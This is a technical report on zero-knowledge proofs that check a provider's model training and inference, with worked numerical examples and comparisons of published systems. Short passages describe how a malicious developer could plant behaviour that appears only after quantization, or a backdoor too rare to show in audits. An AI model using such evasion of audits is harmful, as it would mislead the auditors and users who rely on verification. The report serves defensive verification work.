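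*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to check the model without having its weights. The user inserts three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and encrypts the whole prompt. A setting keeps the extra tokens from influencing the rest of the text. The provider, who cannot tell which tokens are extra, runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns the model's scores at every position. The user then compares the scores for the extra tokens with a stored list.

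These scores are very sensitive to the weights. Rounding differences between honest runs totaled at most 10.9, while one more training step on a single text changed the total by at least 471. A provider can still cheat slightly by leaving out one token. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the dropped token would not be one of the three extra tokens about 97% of the time, but the provider would save almost no computation.

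| Method | What the checker needs | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Many answers from the genuine model | The source of those answers |
| Attested hardware | The expected hash and reviewed software | The chip's manufacturer and the software's reviewers |
| TOPLOC | The weights | The party that repeats the computation |
| VeriLLM | The weights | At least one of the checkers |
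| Pal and colleagues' fingerprints | A stored list of scores | Whoever computed the list |

Pal and colleagues assume that the weights are public, so that a trusted party can compute the list. If the model is secret, only the lender can compute it, and the lender could use the weight of 0.5. Pal and colleagues suggest that whoever computes the list might also supply a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. For the lender's customers, this would have to be a proof of inference, showing that the model behind C_w produced the stored scores.

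## Joining the two proofs through one commitment

The lender can close both gaps if its proofs of inference refer to the same commitment as its proof of training. A customer who accepts both kinds of proof then knows that the model whose training was proven computed the score. Neither relation has to change, because the commitment's binding property links the proofs.

### Why the two models must be the same

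The argument uses the formal definition of knowledge soundness, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give in their security analysis. It requires that for every provider with limited computing power, there is an algorithm, called an extractor, that recovers a valid witness from that provider whenever its proof passes, except with negligible probability. Nobody runs the extractor in practice. Cryptographers use its existence to define precisely what "the provider knows the weights" means.

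Suppose a verifier has accepted a proof of training for C_D and C_M, and a proof of inference for C_M, the input x and the output y.

1. The extractor for the proof of training recovers data D, random numbers r, a model M and a number ρ, with C_M = Commit(M; ρ) and M = T(D, r). The definition of Melissaris and colleagues guarantees this step.
2. The extractor for the proof of inference recovers a model M′ and a number ρ′, with C_M = Commit(M′; ρ′) and y = f(M′, x).
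3. If M and M′ were different, the provider's program and the two extractors would together form a feasible method of opening C_M to two values. Binding rules this out, so M = M′.
4. Substituting M for M′ gives y = f(T(D, r), x).

The answer is therefore what the stated architecture computes from x, using the weights that the stated procedure produced from the data behind C_D.

### How the errors add up

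This argument can fail in three ways. A proof of training may pass although the extractor finds no valid witness, which happens with probability ε_train at most. The same can happen to each proof of inference, with probability ε_inf. Finally, the provider may manage to break the commitment, with probability ε_bind. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. For Q answers, the probability that any accepted answer came from a model other than the trained one is therefore at most

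ε_train + Q·ε_inf + ε_bind

The training error counts once because one proof of training serves all the answers. The binding error also counts once, because a single pair of different openings breaks the commitment. But the algorithm that finds this pair has to run the provider's program and Q + 1 extractors, so ε_bind must be small even for algorithms that do that much computation.

If all three errors are 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the lender answers a million customers (about 2²⁰), the bound is just over 2⁻⁸⁰. A customer who cares only about their own answer can set Q to 1, which gives 3 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

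The training proof's error may be a sum over many proofs. In ZkAudit, a run with n examples and t steps involves up to n + 4t hashes, commitments and proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give a formula that divides the bits of security by this number, which would leave far less than one bit after a million steps. This is too pessimistic, because N errors of 2⁻¹²⁸ add up to N × 2⁻¹²⁸, a loss of only log₂ N bits. Their own estimate that a long run loses about 25 bits follows this rule.

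### What goes wrong without each assumption

A toy version of a Pedersen commitment, a standard type, shows why the argument needs every assumption. At a scale of 10, the lender's training run ends at a weight of 9, and the weight of 0.5 that it would like to serve becomes 5. The commitment is the remainder after division by 23:

Commit(w; ρ) = 2^w · 3^ρ mod 23

The lender commits to 9 with ρ = 1 and publishes the result, 18. A weight of 5 with ρ = 7 also gives 18. Every weight from 0 to 10 has some ρ that gives 18, so no one can learn anything about the weight from the published number. In a real system the numbers are so large that a lender who knows one opening cannot feasibly find another.

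Suppose first that the proof of inference is sound but not knowledge-sound, so an accepted proof shows only that the statement is true. The statement "some weight matches 18 and turns 3 into 1.5" is true, because the weight 5 and the number 7 together satisfy it. Soundness therefore doesn't stop the lender from proving the answer 1.5, even if it doesn't know that 7 is the number it needs.

A proof of training with the same weakness allows the opposite failure. The lender skips training, commits to 5 with ρ = 7 and publishes 18. Its proofs of inference for the answer 1.5 are valid. The statement "some weight produced by training matches 18" is also true, because training would produce the weight 9, which also matches 18, even though the lender never computed it.

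If the commitment isn't binding, the argument fails even though both proofs are knowledge-sound. Anyone who knows that 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23 can rewrite the commitment as 2^(w + 8ρ) and find a ρ that opens it to any weight. The lender can then use the weight 9 in the proof of training and 5 in the proofs of inference, so both extractors succeed but recover different models.

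A provider could learn such a secret during setup. ZkAudit can use KZG commitments, whose public parameters come from a secret random number, and anyone who kept that number could open a commitment to false values. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rely on parameters generated jointly by more than 75 participants, which are safe if at least one participant was honest. They also mention a type of commitment that has no such secret but makes proofs larger.

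### The reply of 1.5

In the one-weight example, the lender has loaded 0.5 onto its server, so a customer who sends 3 gets back 1.5. To prove this reply for C_w, the lender needs a weight that opens C_w and gives 1.5 when multiplied by 3. Only 0.5 gives that result, but the lender can open C_w only to 0.92, so it can no longer prove the reply.

It could still send 1.5 without a proof, and the customer's software would have to treat the missing proof as a failure. It could also commit to 0.5 separately and prove the reply for this new commitment. That proof would pass, but the new commitment would have no proof of training. The customer would notice this only by comparing the two commitments.

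For its reply to pass both checks, the lender has to run the proven model and return 2.76. A lender that proved it had trained without data on applicants' sex can't switch to a model that uses that data without being detected. The customer also doesn't need the reference answers from the genuine model that statistical tests for substitution require.

### ZkAudit: hashing the weights again

ZkAudit joins the two proofs through a hash that the provider publishes at the end of training, computed from the final weights and a random number. When a user later names a function to audit, the circuit for the later proof takes the weights as private input, computes the function and hashes the weights again. The new hash is a public output, so the user can compare it with the one from training.

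The function can be the model itself, applied to the user's input, so the later proof can be a proof of inference. ZkAudit uses the same proof system, halo2, for both proofs. Balan and colleagues cite it as evidence that linking proofs of training and inference directly is feasible. However, the provider has to hash every weight again in every later proof, which can take far more computation than running the model.

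### Arc: receipts from training to inference

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a design for organisations, such as banks with separate credit histories, that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. It builds on multi-party computation, in which several computers hold random shares of each value and calculate with those shares. For example, 28 could be split into 75 on one computer and −47 on another, and neither computer can learn anything about 28 from its own share.

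Besides proofs of training and inference, Arc defines a proof of consistency. This shows that the values a party feeds into a computation are the ones it committed to earlier. Arc collects the evidence in receipts:

1. Each data owner commits to its dataset and proves that its input matches.
2. The computers train the model and commit to it and to the random numbers they used. They then sign the list of commitments jointly or attach a proof of training.
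3. The data owners check that their own commitments are on the list and sign it. The list and the signatures form the training receipt, which the model's owner keeps.
4. A client requests a model by its commitment. The computers stop if the owner's receipt contains a different commitment, or if the model that the owner supplies doesn't match it.
5. The computers calculate the answer, commit to the input and the answer, and sign again or attach a proof of inference. The client's receipt includes the commitments and signatures from training.

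A client can use this receipt much later to request an audit, for instance to learn which training examples influenced a decision. The owners must then supply the same data and model as before, and the protocol identifies anyone who supplies something else or blocks the audit.

A joint signature is sufficient when several parties compute together, because an honest party among them wouldn't sign a false result. If a single company trains on data it can read, there may be no such honest party, so Arc requires a proof of training instead. If the company also computes answers alone, it needs proofs of inference. The proofs of training and inference then contain the same model commitment, as in the composition argument.

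Arc assumes that attackers may control parties in every phase and break the protocol's rules at will. In any phase that uses multi-party computation, at least one computing party must be honest, and some of the faster protocols need an honest majority. At least one of the parties that supply inputs or receive outputs must also be honest. Everyone except the clients needs a cryptographic identity so that others can check their signatures. The lender can't meet the requirement for an honest computing party by running several computers of its own, so it would have to involve an independent organisation or produce both zero-knowledge proofs. Lycklama and colleagues measured training and audits only with multi-party computation, so for the version with proofs of training they provide a security proof but no running times.

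The proof of consistency treats the committed values as the coefficients of a polynomial. Three weights of 5, 2 and 7 become 5 + 2β + 7β². The parties pick a random β, for example 10, and compute 725 from the shares. The owner then proves that the committed polynomial equals 725 at β = 10. If the owner had supplied 5, 3 and 7, the parties would have computed 735. As in sumcheck, a random point from a large field almost certainly exposes any difference. The owner adds a random mask to both sides because 725 would reveal something about the weights. According to Lycklama and colleagues, this check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested, and its commitments are up to a million times smaller.

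### Separate proofs or one large proof

A provider could avoid linking two proofs by proving training and inference in a single circuit. Balan and colleagues argue against this because engineers might have to redesign the circuit for each architecture and data format, and the provider would have to prove the training again for every answer. They add that a proof system that works well for training may be inefficient for inference.

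The second reason is the most serious. Kaizen's proof would take months for a long training run, and a provider can accept that delay once per model but not once per answer.

Balan and colleagues instead propose a chain of stages. At each stage, the provider takes the outputs and commitments of the previous stage, checks that they match, does the stage's own work and commits to the result. It then proves that it did all of this correctly. The step-by-step proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* already has this form, and the last hash in its chain is a natural place to attach proofs of inference.

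In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no complete implementation of their six-stage pipeline. Besides training and inference, it covers data sources, data preparation, model evaluation and unlearning, so building it is more demanding than joining two proofs.

Work published in 2026 still mostly treats training and inference separately. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares nine systems, of which five prove inference, two prove fine-tuning and two prove selected properties of training or of the trained model. None appears in more than one group. The table lists only representative systems, so somebody may have built a complete pipeline. Allen and colleagues write that researchers are still working on definitions and prototypes for proofs of training. Joining zkLLMPoT, one of the nine systems, to a proof of inference would show a user how well the answering model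 did on an auditor's test, but not how the provider trained it.

Commercial use is at an early stage even for inference alone. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a product. It estimated that the largest models would need orders of magnitude more computation than is commercially viable. That estimate may already be out of date. The vendor of Attestable, one of the inference systems that Xia and colleagues list, reports proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU, but Attestable covers only inference.

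### Different fields and commitment formats

The composition argument assumes that both proofs contain the same commitment. In practice, researchers often design separate proof systems for training and inference, each with its own finite field and type of commitment. The provider then publishes a commitment for each and has to prove that the two contain the same weights.

Checking that both proofs use the same weights is harder than comparing two lists, because the same integer can look different in different fields. In a field of 101 elements, −10 becomes 91, while in a field of 103 elements it becomes 93. Different weights can also be mistaken for the same one. The number 106 wraps to 5 in the smaller field and to 3 in the larger one, so a check might wrongly accept 5 and 3 as the same weight. Range proofs have to rule this out by showing that every weight is small.

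Arc's test with a random point doesn't work across fields either. The polynomial with the weights 5, 2 and 7 as coefficients equals 725 at 10, which wraps to 18 in one field and to 4 in the other, so comparing the two values doesn't show whether the weights agree. The provider could imitate the arithmetic of one field inside a circuit over the other, but every imitated multiplication takes many gates. Balan and colleagues note that a separate proof can always connect the two commitments, but doubt it would be efficient.

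The provider needs to prove only once per model that the two commitments contain the same weights, and users need to check this proof only once, because the statement doesn't involve any user's input. The error bound then grows by the error of this extra proof and the binding error of the second commitment, neither of which depends on Q.

Among the systems Xia and colleagues list, VeriLoRA and zkLLM use the field of the same elliptic curve, BLS12-381, and similar commitments. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and zkLLM proves inference. DeepProve uses a different curve. Even with a matching field, a training system and an inference system would still have to represent the weights as the same integers. If the provider rounds or otherwise changes the weights between training and serving, the two commitments contain different values and the provider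 cannot prove them equal.

Balan and colleagues add that a proof of inference applies to the circuit an engineer made from the model. The user has to either trust or check that this circuit represents the model faithfully.

### Artemis: a cheaper link

Even within one field, connecting a proof to a published commitment can take more computation than the model itself. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as Arc, studies this problem for proofs of inference. It points out that most earlier work measured only the proof of the calculation and ignored the link to a commitment.

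Proof systems like halo2 arrange all the values of a calculation in a large grid and commit to each column. These column commitments cover the weights, but the weights are scattered among intermediate results and other values. The published commitment covers only the weights, in their original order, so it doesn't directly match the column commitments.

One solution is to hash the weights again inside the circuit, as in ZkAudit. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such circuits. Lunar, an earlier method, instead proves separately how each block of weights has moved within the grid. For MobileNet, it needs 20 proofs of movement and 20 proofs of equality.

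Artemis copies the weights into extra columns in the right order and applies Arc's polynomial test inside the proof. For the weights 5, 2 and 7 and β = 10, the circuit starts from the last weight and computes 7 × 10 + 2 = 72, then 72 × 10 + 5 = 725. Each further weight takes one multiplication and one addition, far fewer operations than a hash needs. The provider also opens the published commitment at 10, and the user checks that the two values agree.

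The provider must commit to the copied weights before it learns β. If it knew that β was 10, it could use 15, 1 and 7 instead, which also give 725. A random mask hides the value, but a provider could cheat by choosing a false mask that offsets the difference between two sets of weights. Artemis therefore multiplies the weights by a second random number, which the provider learns only after committing to the mask. Such details are easy to get wrong, and Lycklama and colleagues thank an anonymous reviewer for finding an error in an earlier version of their protocol.

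The measurements cover proofs for seven models with 8,100 to 81 million weights. The table compares the methods with a proof that has no link to a commitment.

| Measurement with KZG commitments | No link | Poseidon hash | Artemis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving time, all models tested | 1 | 3.3 to 17.1 times | At most 1.15 times |
| Proving time, VGG-16 | 1 | 11.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Memory, VGG-16 | 84 GB | 633 GB | 95 GB |
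| Memory, small version of GPT-2 | 609 GB | Over 4,096 GB, did not finish | 679 GB |

With commitments that don't depend on a secret setup, Artemis increases proving time by 3% to 45% and hardly changes the size of the proofs. These results cover only proofs of inference, for models far smaller than today's language models. Artemis could connect a proof of inference to a commitment from a proof of training, but only if both use the same field.

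Lycklama and colleagues also warn that a link can leak the weights. In VerITAS, a system for edited photographs, each proof reveals a few values of the committed polynomial. Random values in the commitment could mask these, but the provider would have to know in advance how many proofs it will make. This is a serious concern for a model that answers users for months. EZKL, a widely used software library, avoids nearly all the extra computation by leaving out the random values, so its commitments don't provide zero knowledge.

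Proof systems built on sumcheck, such as zkLLM, commit to the weights separately from the start and open that commitment in each proof. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues found that opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. That is roughly 30% of the proving time for the short text and less than 5% for the long one.

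### What the user still has to compare

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider publishes a commitment and the user checks each answer against it. The user can't tell from the mathematics whether this is the right commitment.

The user's software must first compare the commitment in the reply's proof with the one in the proof of training. It must also check that the two proofs' public descriptions are compatible, because a proof of training for one architecture shows little about weights that the provider uses in another.

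The customer then needs to know which commitment belongs to the product. Suppose the lender advertises "Credit Score 3" and has trained several models, each with a valid proof. It could use an older model for some customers, and both proofs would pass. It could also keep using a model trained on a deleted record. After the record (1, 2) is deleted, the old weight of 0.92 still has a valid proof of training, so the lender can keep serving it with proofs that join through the old commitment. Only a customer who knows that the lender has withdrawn that commitment would object.

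The lender must also publish a single commitment for the product before applications arrive, so that all customers see the same one. Otherwise, it could train 1,000 models with different seeds, prove the training of each one, and pick a model for each applicant after reading their application. Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the lender could reverse some fairly confident decisions this way. Each rejected applicant would still hold valid proofs of training and inference with matching commitments.

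### Public logs

A public log could help with the last two comparisons. For each model, it would list the product's name, the date, the commitments to the data and the weights, the descriptions of the training procedure and the architecture, and the proof of training. The operator could add entries but never change or remove them, so it would record a withdrawal as a new entry.

Customers don't have to download the whole log. The operator can arrange it as a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. For four entries a, b, c and d, the root is

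H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To show that c is in the log, the operator sends d and H(a, b), and the customer recomputes the root. For a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind for the certificates that identify websites.

Two customers with the same root are looking at the same log. But the operator could keep two logs and show each customer a different root, so customers need a way to compare roots or a source for them that everyone can see. The lender could also list two current models under one name in a single log. A customer who checks only one entry would miss this, so someone, such as a regulator or a consumer group, has to read all the entries. Even then, the log shows only what the lender declared and when.

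Balan and colleagues suggest that registries like DECORAIT could store lasting records of which model produced an output. DECORAIT stores information about the origin of images on a blockchain, and it can find an image's record even after someone has stripped that information from the file. Someone can also strip a proof from an AI-generated file. Balan and colleagues found no general standard for distributing zero-knowledge proofs, only standards within particular systems such as certain blockchains.

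Some providers won't want to publish their architecture or training procedure, which the proofs reveal. For them, Balan and colleagues propose that a regulator check the proofs privately and issue a certificate. The regulator could sign a statement linking the product's name to the commitment, and customers would compare this commitment with the one in the reply they receive. Customers would have to trust the regulator about the training, but if the architecture is public, they could still check for themselves that the certified model produced the reply.

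## When the served model is a changed version of the proven one

A regulator's certificate and the joined proofs behind it refer to one commitment, which opens to one exact set of weights. Honest providers often serve slightly different weights because they round them to fewer bits to fit the model on fewer GPUs, train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), or release weekly updates. After any change to the weights, however small, the proof of training no longer applies to the served model.

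### Rounding 0.92 to 0.9

Suppose the lender rounds its stored weight to one decimal place, from 0.92 to 0.9. A customer who sends 3 then receives 2.7 instead of 2.76. The lender can't prove this answer for C_w, because only a weight of 0.9 produces it. The customer's software can't distinguish an honest lender that rounded from a dishonest one that swapped in another model.

The lender can repair the link by committing to the rounded weight as well and proving how the two commitments are related. The statement consists of the old commitment C_w, the new commitment C_w′ and a public rounding rule R. The witness consists of both weights and the random numbers ρ and ρ′. The relation returns yes if all three equations hold:

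C_w = Commit(w; ρ)

C_w′ = Commit(w′; ρ′)

w′ = R(w)

In integers, the old weight is 92 hundredths and the new one is 9 tenths, so R divides by 10 and rounds. ZkAudit's method for checking a rounded division works here too. The provider supplies the quotient 9 and the remainder 14, which satisfy

2 × 92 + 10 = 2 × 10 × 9 + 14

and proves that the remainder lies between 0 and 19. A quotient of 8 would need a remainder of 34, and a quotient of 10 would need −6, so only 9 passes.

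The lender now has a proof of training for C_w, a proof of rounding from C_w to C_w′, and proofs of inference for C_w′. By the same argument as before, the customer's answer is f(R(T(D, r)), x). The lender proves the rounding once per model. In a large network this proof must check every weight, but so must a proof of a single training step, which also rounds every weight after updating it.

Claims about the model's origin still hold after rounding, because the weight of 0.9 comes from the same data and the same procedure, followed by a public rule that uses no further data. But rounding can make claims about the model's behaviour false. If the lender approves every score of at least 2.75, this customer is approved by the original model and refused by the rounded one. An auditor who measured the original model's accuracy has to measure it again after rounding.

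### What "the same model" could mean

So far, this report has treated two proofs as being about the same model only if their committed weights are exactly equal. That test is too strict when the weights have only been rounded. It is also too lenient, because a provider can put a new hidden instruction in front of every question, which can completely change the answers without changing the weights.

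A proven chain of changes is more flexible. The served model counts as the proven one if the provider has proved every step between them. But the auditor must decide beforehand which steps to allow, because "subtract 0.42" is also a public rule, and the lender could prove that it leads from 0.92 to 0.5.

The auditor could instead compare outputs. Yoon and colleagues define the fidelity error of a rounded model as

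δ = average of d(M(x), M′(x)) over inputs x

where d is some measure of the difference between two outputs. With weights of 0.92 and 0.9 and the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the outputs differ by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, so the fidelity error is 0.04. The auditor could accept any model whose error is below a threshold.

An average can hide rare failures, such as a back door triggered by one input in a million, which hardly affects it. Small differences also add up over updates. If the lender starts with a weight of 0.92 and lowers it by 0.02 every week, each model is close to the last, but after 21 weeks the weight is 0.5. Comparing each update with the original model would reveal this drift, but it would also limit how far an honest provider can improve its model. Closeness also doesn't prove how a model was made, since a provider could type in a weight of 0.9 without training anything.

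The right threshold also depends on what the provider promised. Wang and colleagues treat running an 8-bit version while claiming full precision as an attack on VeriLLM. Their checkers compare the model's internal values with thresholds taken from honest full-precision runs. These thresholds are meant to be tight enough to reject the 8-bit version. A customer who knowingly bought the 8-bit version would need different thresholds.

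| Change | Are the weights equal? | What the provider would prove | Are the outputs close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to fewer bits | No | The new weights are the stated rounding of the old ones | Usually |
| Fine-tuning | No | The stated procedure led from the old weights to the new ones, using a second committed dataset | Not on the tasks that the provider wanted to change |
| Added adapter | Only the original weights | The served weights are the old ones plus a committed adapter, and a stated procedure produced the adapter | Depends on the adapter |
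| New system prompt | Yes | The old and new configurations contain the same weights and differ only in the prompt | Often not |
| Weekly update | No | The fine-tuning relation, from last week's commitment to this week's | From week to week, but perhaps not over a year |

Only the chain can support claims about a model's origin, and the auditor has to consider every link. If the lender fine-tunes a model on new data, the old proof that training used no data on applicants' sex doesn't cover the new dataset. The auditor also has to add up the computing power used in all the links. The chain also shows which models descend from a withdrawn one. After the person behind the example (1, 2) asks for deletion, the lender must stop serving the rounded weight of 0.9 too, because it comes from the same training run.

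### A rounding rule has to fix every detail

The instruction "round to four bits" does not fully specify how to compress a large network. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied GGUF files, a popular format for compressed models that people run on their own computers. The developer signs the original weights, but usually someone else compresses them. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 198 were suitable for the study. None of these recorded the software environment that produced the files, so no one could repeat the compression from the published record alone.

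Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate the files from four collections that disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details, which omitted a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds when it multiplies and adds, and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. With this information, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors.

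A public rule R therefore has to specify the source weights, the precision of each part and the exact arithmetic. Many compression programs also run sample text through the model to learn which weights matter most, so the statement needs a commitment to that text or to the statistics computed from it. A circuit avoids the compiler problem because integer arithmetic has only one result. But if a provider compressed its model with an ordinary program, its file may differ from the circuit's in a few places, and it would then have to serve the circuit's version.

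Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could distinguish harmless compiler differences from tampering. Random changes were detectable once they affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but a targeted edit to the table that turns tokens into numbers escaped detection. They therefore recommend that auditors require an exact match rather than ignore a few small differences.

Even an exact match doesn't make the compressed model safe. Weights of 0.949 and 0.951 are almost equal, but they round to 0.9 and 1.0. A malicious developer can place many weights near such boundaries, so that the original model behaves well in an audit but the correctly rounded one doesn't. Liu and Tsai say their method can't detect malicious source weights, because repeating an honest compression reproduces the same file.

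### Fine-tuning and adapters

A proof of fine-tuning is a proof of training that starts from committed weights. If D′ is the new dataset, T′ the procedure and r′ its random numbers, the provider proves that

M′ = T′(M, D′, r′)

where M is the model behind the old commitment. Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than training from scratch, and most providers make it cheaper still with a method called LoRA. This leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

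y = (W + B·A)·x

If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains about 26 million weights. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they contain only 81,920. The provider still has to prove the forward and backward passes through the whole network, but only A and B need updates.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of VeriLoRA, originally also called zkLoRA, on six language models. On one A100 GPU, proving one training step on a single example took about 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than four seconds. The commitments, timed separately, took 156 to 554 seconds. For the largest model, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days, or more than nine if every step needs new commitments.

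*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, reports much shorter times. A step on texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Doubling the text length at rank 8 raised the time to 40 seconds. Merging the proofs of 10,000 steps took another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was 4.1 or 5.7 MB, depending on the proof system, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. The fixed-point version had 2% to 3% higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuning. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices.

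These times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because the paper doesn't name its base model or give the model's size. The paper's default batch has 64 examples, so 16.8 seconds is surprisingly fast next to VeriLoRA's two minutes or more for a single example.

Its circuit also accepts a new weight that lies within a small tolerance of the exact update. The paper argues that a provider can't exploit this, because the limit applies at every step. But deviations in the same direction could add up. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 1,000 steps could move a weight by 0.1.

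Both systems take the base model as given. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* starts from the hash of a public model, so a customer learns how the provider adapted that model but not how its developer trained it. No one can yet prove the full training of a large language model, so a chain of proofs for such a model has to start from a base that people trust for reasons other than a proof.

A provider can merge an adapter into the weights or store it separately. With separate storage, one commitment to the base model can serve many customers, each with their own adapter. Each proof of inference then refers to two commitments, and the customer has to check both. In the worked example, an adapter with B = −0.6 and A = 0.7 adds −0.42 to the base weight, so the lender could serve a weight of 0.5 while truthfully stating that its proofs use the proven base model.

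### Integer models on floating-point servers

Converting an ordinary floating-point model into a provable integer one means rounding the intermediate values in every layer as well as the weights. Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models and found that the precision of the intermediate values affects quality considerably more than the precision of the weights. The floating-point model has no single correct output, so no exact relation can connect its outputs to the integer model's, and the provider can only measure how close they are.

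Solberg gives the most detailed measurements, comparing Sable's integer versions of three models with the 16-bit originals. They include scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, and on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Same first choice of token | Increase in perplexity | Loss on MMLU | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
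| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

By comparison, models in a common 8-bit floating-point format matched the originals at about 95% of positions and had at most 0.7% higher perplexity. The proof's requirements therefore reduce accuracy more than ordinary compression does. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg traced about a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to compare tokens. With 12-bit numbers, a proof would take an estimated 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384.

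A changed model can behave noticeably differently from the original even when their scores are similar. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its answers by reasoning aloud, compared with 92 for the original. An auditor who looked only at the score would see a loss of 1.7 points and miss this change.

A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to everyone. The proof then covers the model customers use, and an auditor can test that model directly. Solberg wrote a server for this purpose. For a single user, it generated 27.5 tokens per second with Qwen2.5-32B, slightly more than the 8-bit floating-point version on the same GPU. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of that version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

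Sable's proof does not cover the conversion from the original weights to the integer model. Anyone can repeat the conversion in a few minutes if the weights are open, although different hardware may round a few ties differently. A provider with secret weights would need a proof of conversion to link Sable's commitment to its own proof of training.

### Proving floating-point work within tolerances

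The other response is to leave the server as it is and prove that its floating-point results are accurate enough. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does this by dividing the computation into blocks, such as one matrix product. It is an independent researcher's design, although it shares a name with Anthropic's system. The server records each block's inputs and outputs while it answers. Afterwards, the provider proves for a random sample of blocks that the recorded output is close enough to the exact result for the recorded input.

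The tolerance comes from the number format. A common 16-bit format stores a result to within one part in 256. If the lender's server multiplies 0.92 by 3 in this format, the proof accepts anything within about 0.011 of 2.76. It would accept 2.766 but reject 2.7, the result of rounding the weight to 0.9, so the lender can't pass off the rounded weight as the original. Errors don't build up from block to block, because each check starts from the values the server used.

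In tests on five models, this check never rejected an honest result in about 3.8 million blocks and rows of values. But a provider can skip some work and stay within the tolerance, because attention gives many earlier tokens so little weight that leaving them out changes the result by less than normal rounding does. Song estimates that, on a model with 4 billion weights, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to skip could avoid 12–15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more value per attention calculation reduces these figures to 6–8% and 19–37%.

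The method is also less mature than the integer systems. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge.

### Committing to the whole configuration

A provider that commits only to the weights can still change everything else about how the model runs. Song's design therefore uses one published hash to identify the weights together with the number formats, the hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens and the tolerances.

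The same stored integer can represent different weights, depending on the number format. With a scale of 100, 92 means 0.92, but with a scale of 1,000 it means 0.092. A provider could also discard precision by choosing a scale that is too coarse. Song requires a one-time setup proof that the integers in later proofs were correctly decoded from the weights stored on the server, and that each row uses the finest scale at which its numbers still fit. This is a proof of transformation, like the one from 0.92 to 0.9. For the model with 0.6 billion weights, generating the proof took about an hour on a consumer GPU, and checking it took one minute.

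A hidden prompt can change a model's behavior as much as fine-tuning can. Sable's verifier has to see the entire prompt, which some providers want to keep secret. In Song's design, the prompt stays hidden, but changing it changes the identifier. A lender that used one instruction for applicants from a poor district and another for everyone else would need two identifiers, and customers from the two groups would notice if they compared theirs.

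When a provider changes only its prompt, it makes a new commitment to the prompt and settings and reuses its commitment to the weights. The identifier changes, so the provider still has to show that the new one contains the old weights. Song's current version does this by repeating the full setup proof, and a shorter proof for such updates is future work.

The commitment should also cover the rule for choosing tokens. Otherwise, in the earlier example with three tokens weighted 5, 3 and 2, a provider could later change the rule to always pick the third token and still prove that the right model computed the weights.

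### Random values from the client

Even when the rule is fixed, the provider can influence the reply if it can choose the random numbers that go into the rule. With Sable's client nonce, the provider can only give the one valid reply or refuse to answer.

FlashProve-Next combines a client nonce of at least 128 bits with a server nonce of 256 bits and a secret key that the identifier fixes. The client nonce stops the provider from resending an old reply with its proof. Without the server nonce, a client could repeat its own nonce with slightly different questions and gradually learn the model's hidden scores.

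The server nonce also weakens the guarantee. A provider that wants the third token, which has a 20% probability, can keep drawing new server nonces until it gets that token, which takes five attempts on average. Song lists this as an attack that the design doesn't prevent. In a standard coin-tossing protocol, the provider would commit to its nonce before seeing the client's, so it couldn't redraw the nonce without restarting the exchange.

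## Proving only some training steps and some answers

Full proofs take so much computation that many designs for large models check only a random sample of training steps or answers. The auditor may therefore miss a violation. The chance of this depends on how many steps or answers are bad and on whether the provider can predict which ones the auditor will pick.

### The chance of finding a bad item

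Suppose a fraction f of the items is bad and the auditor checks k items at random. A single check misses with probability 1 − f, so all k checks miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

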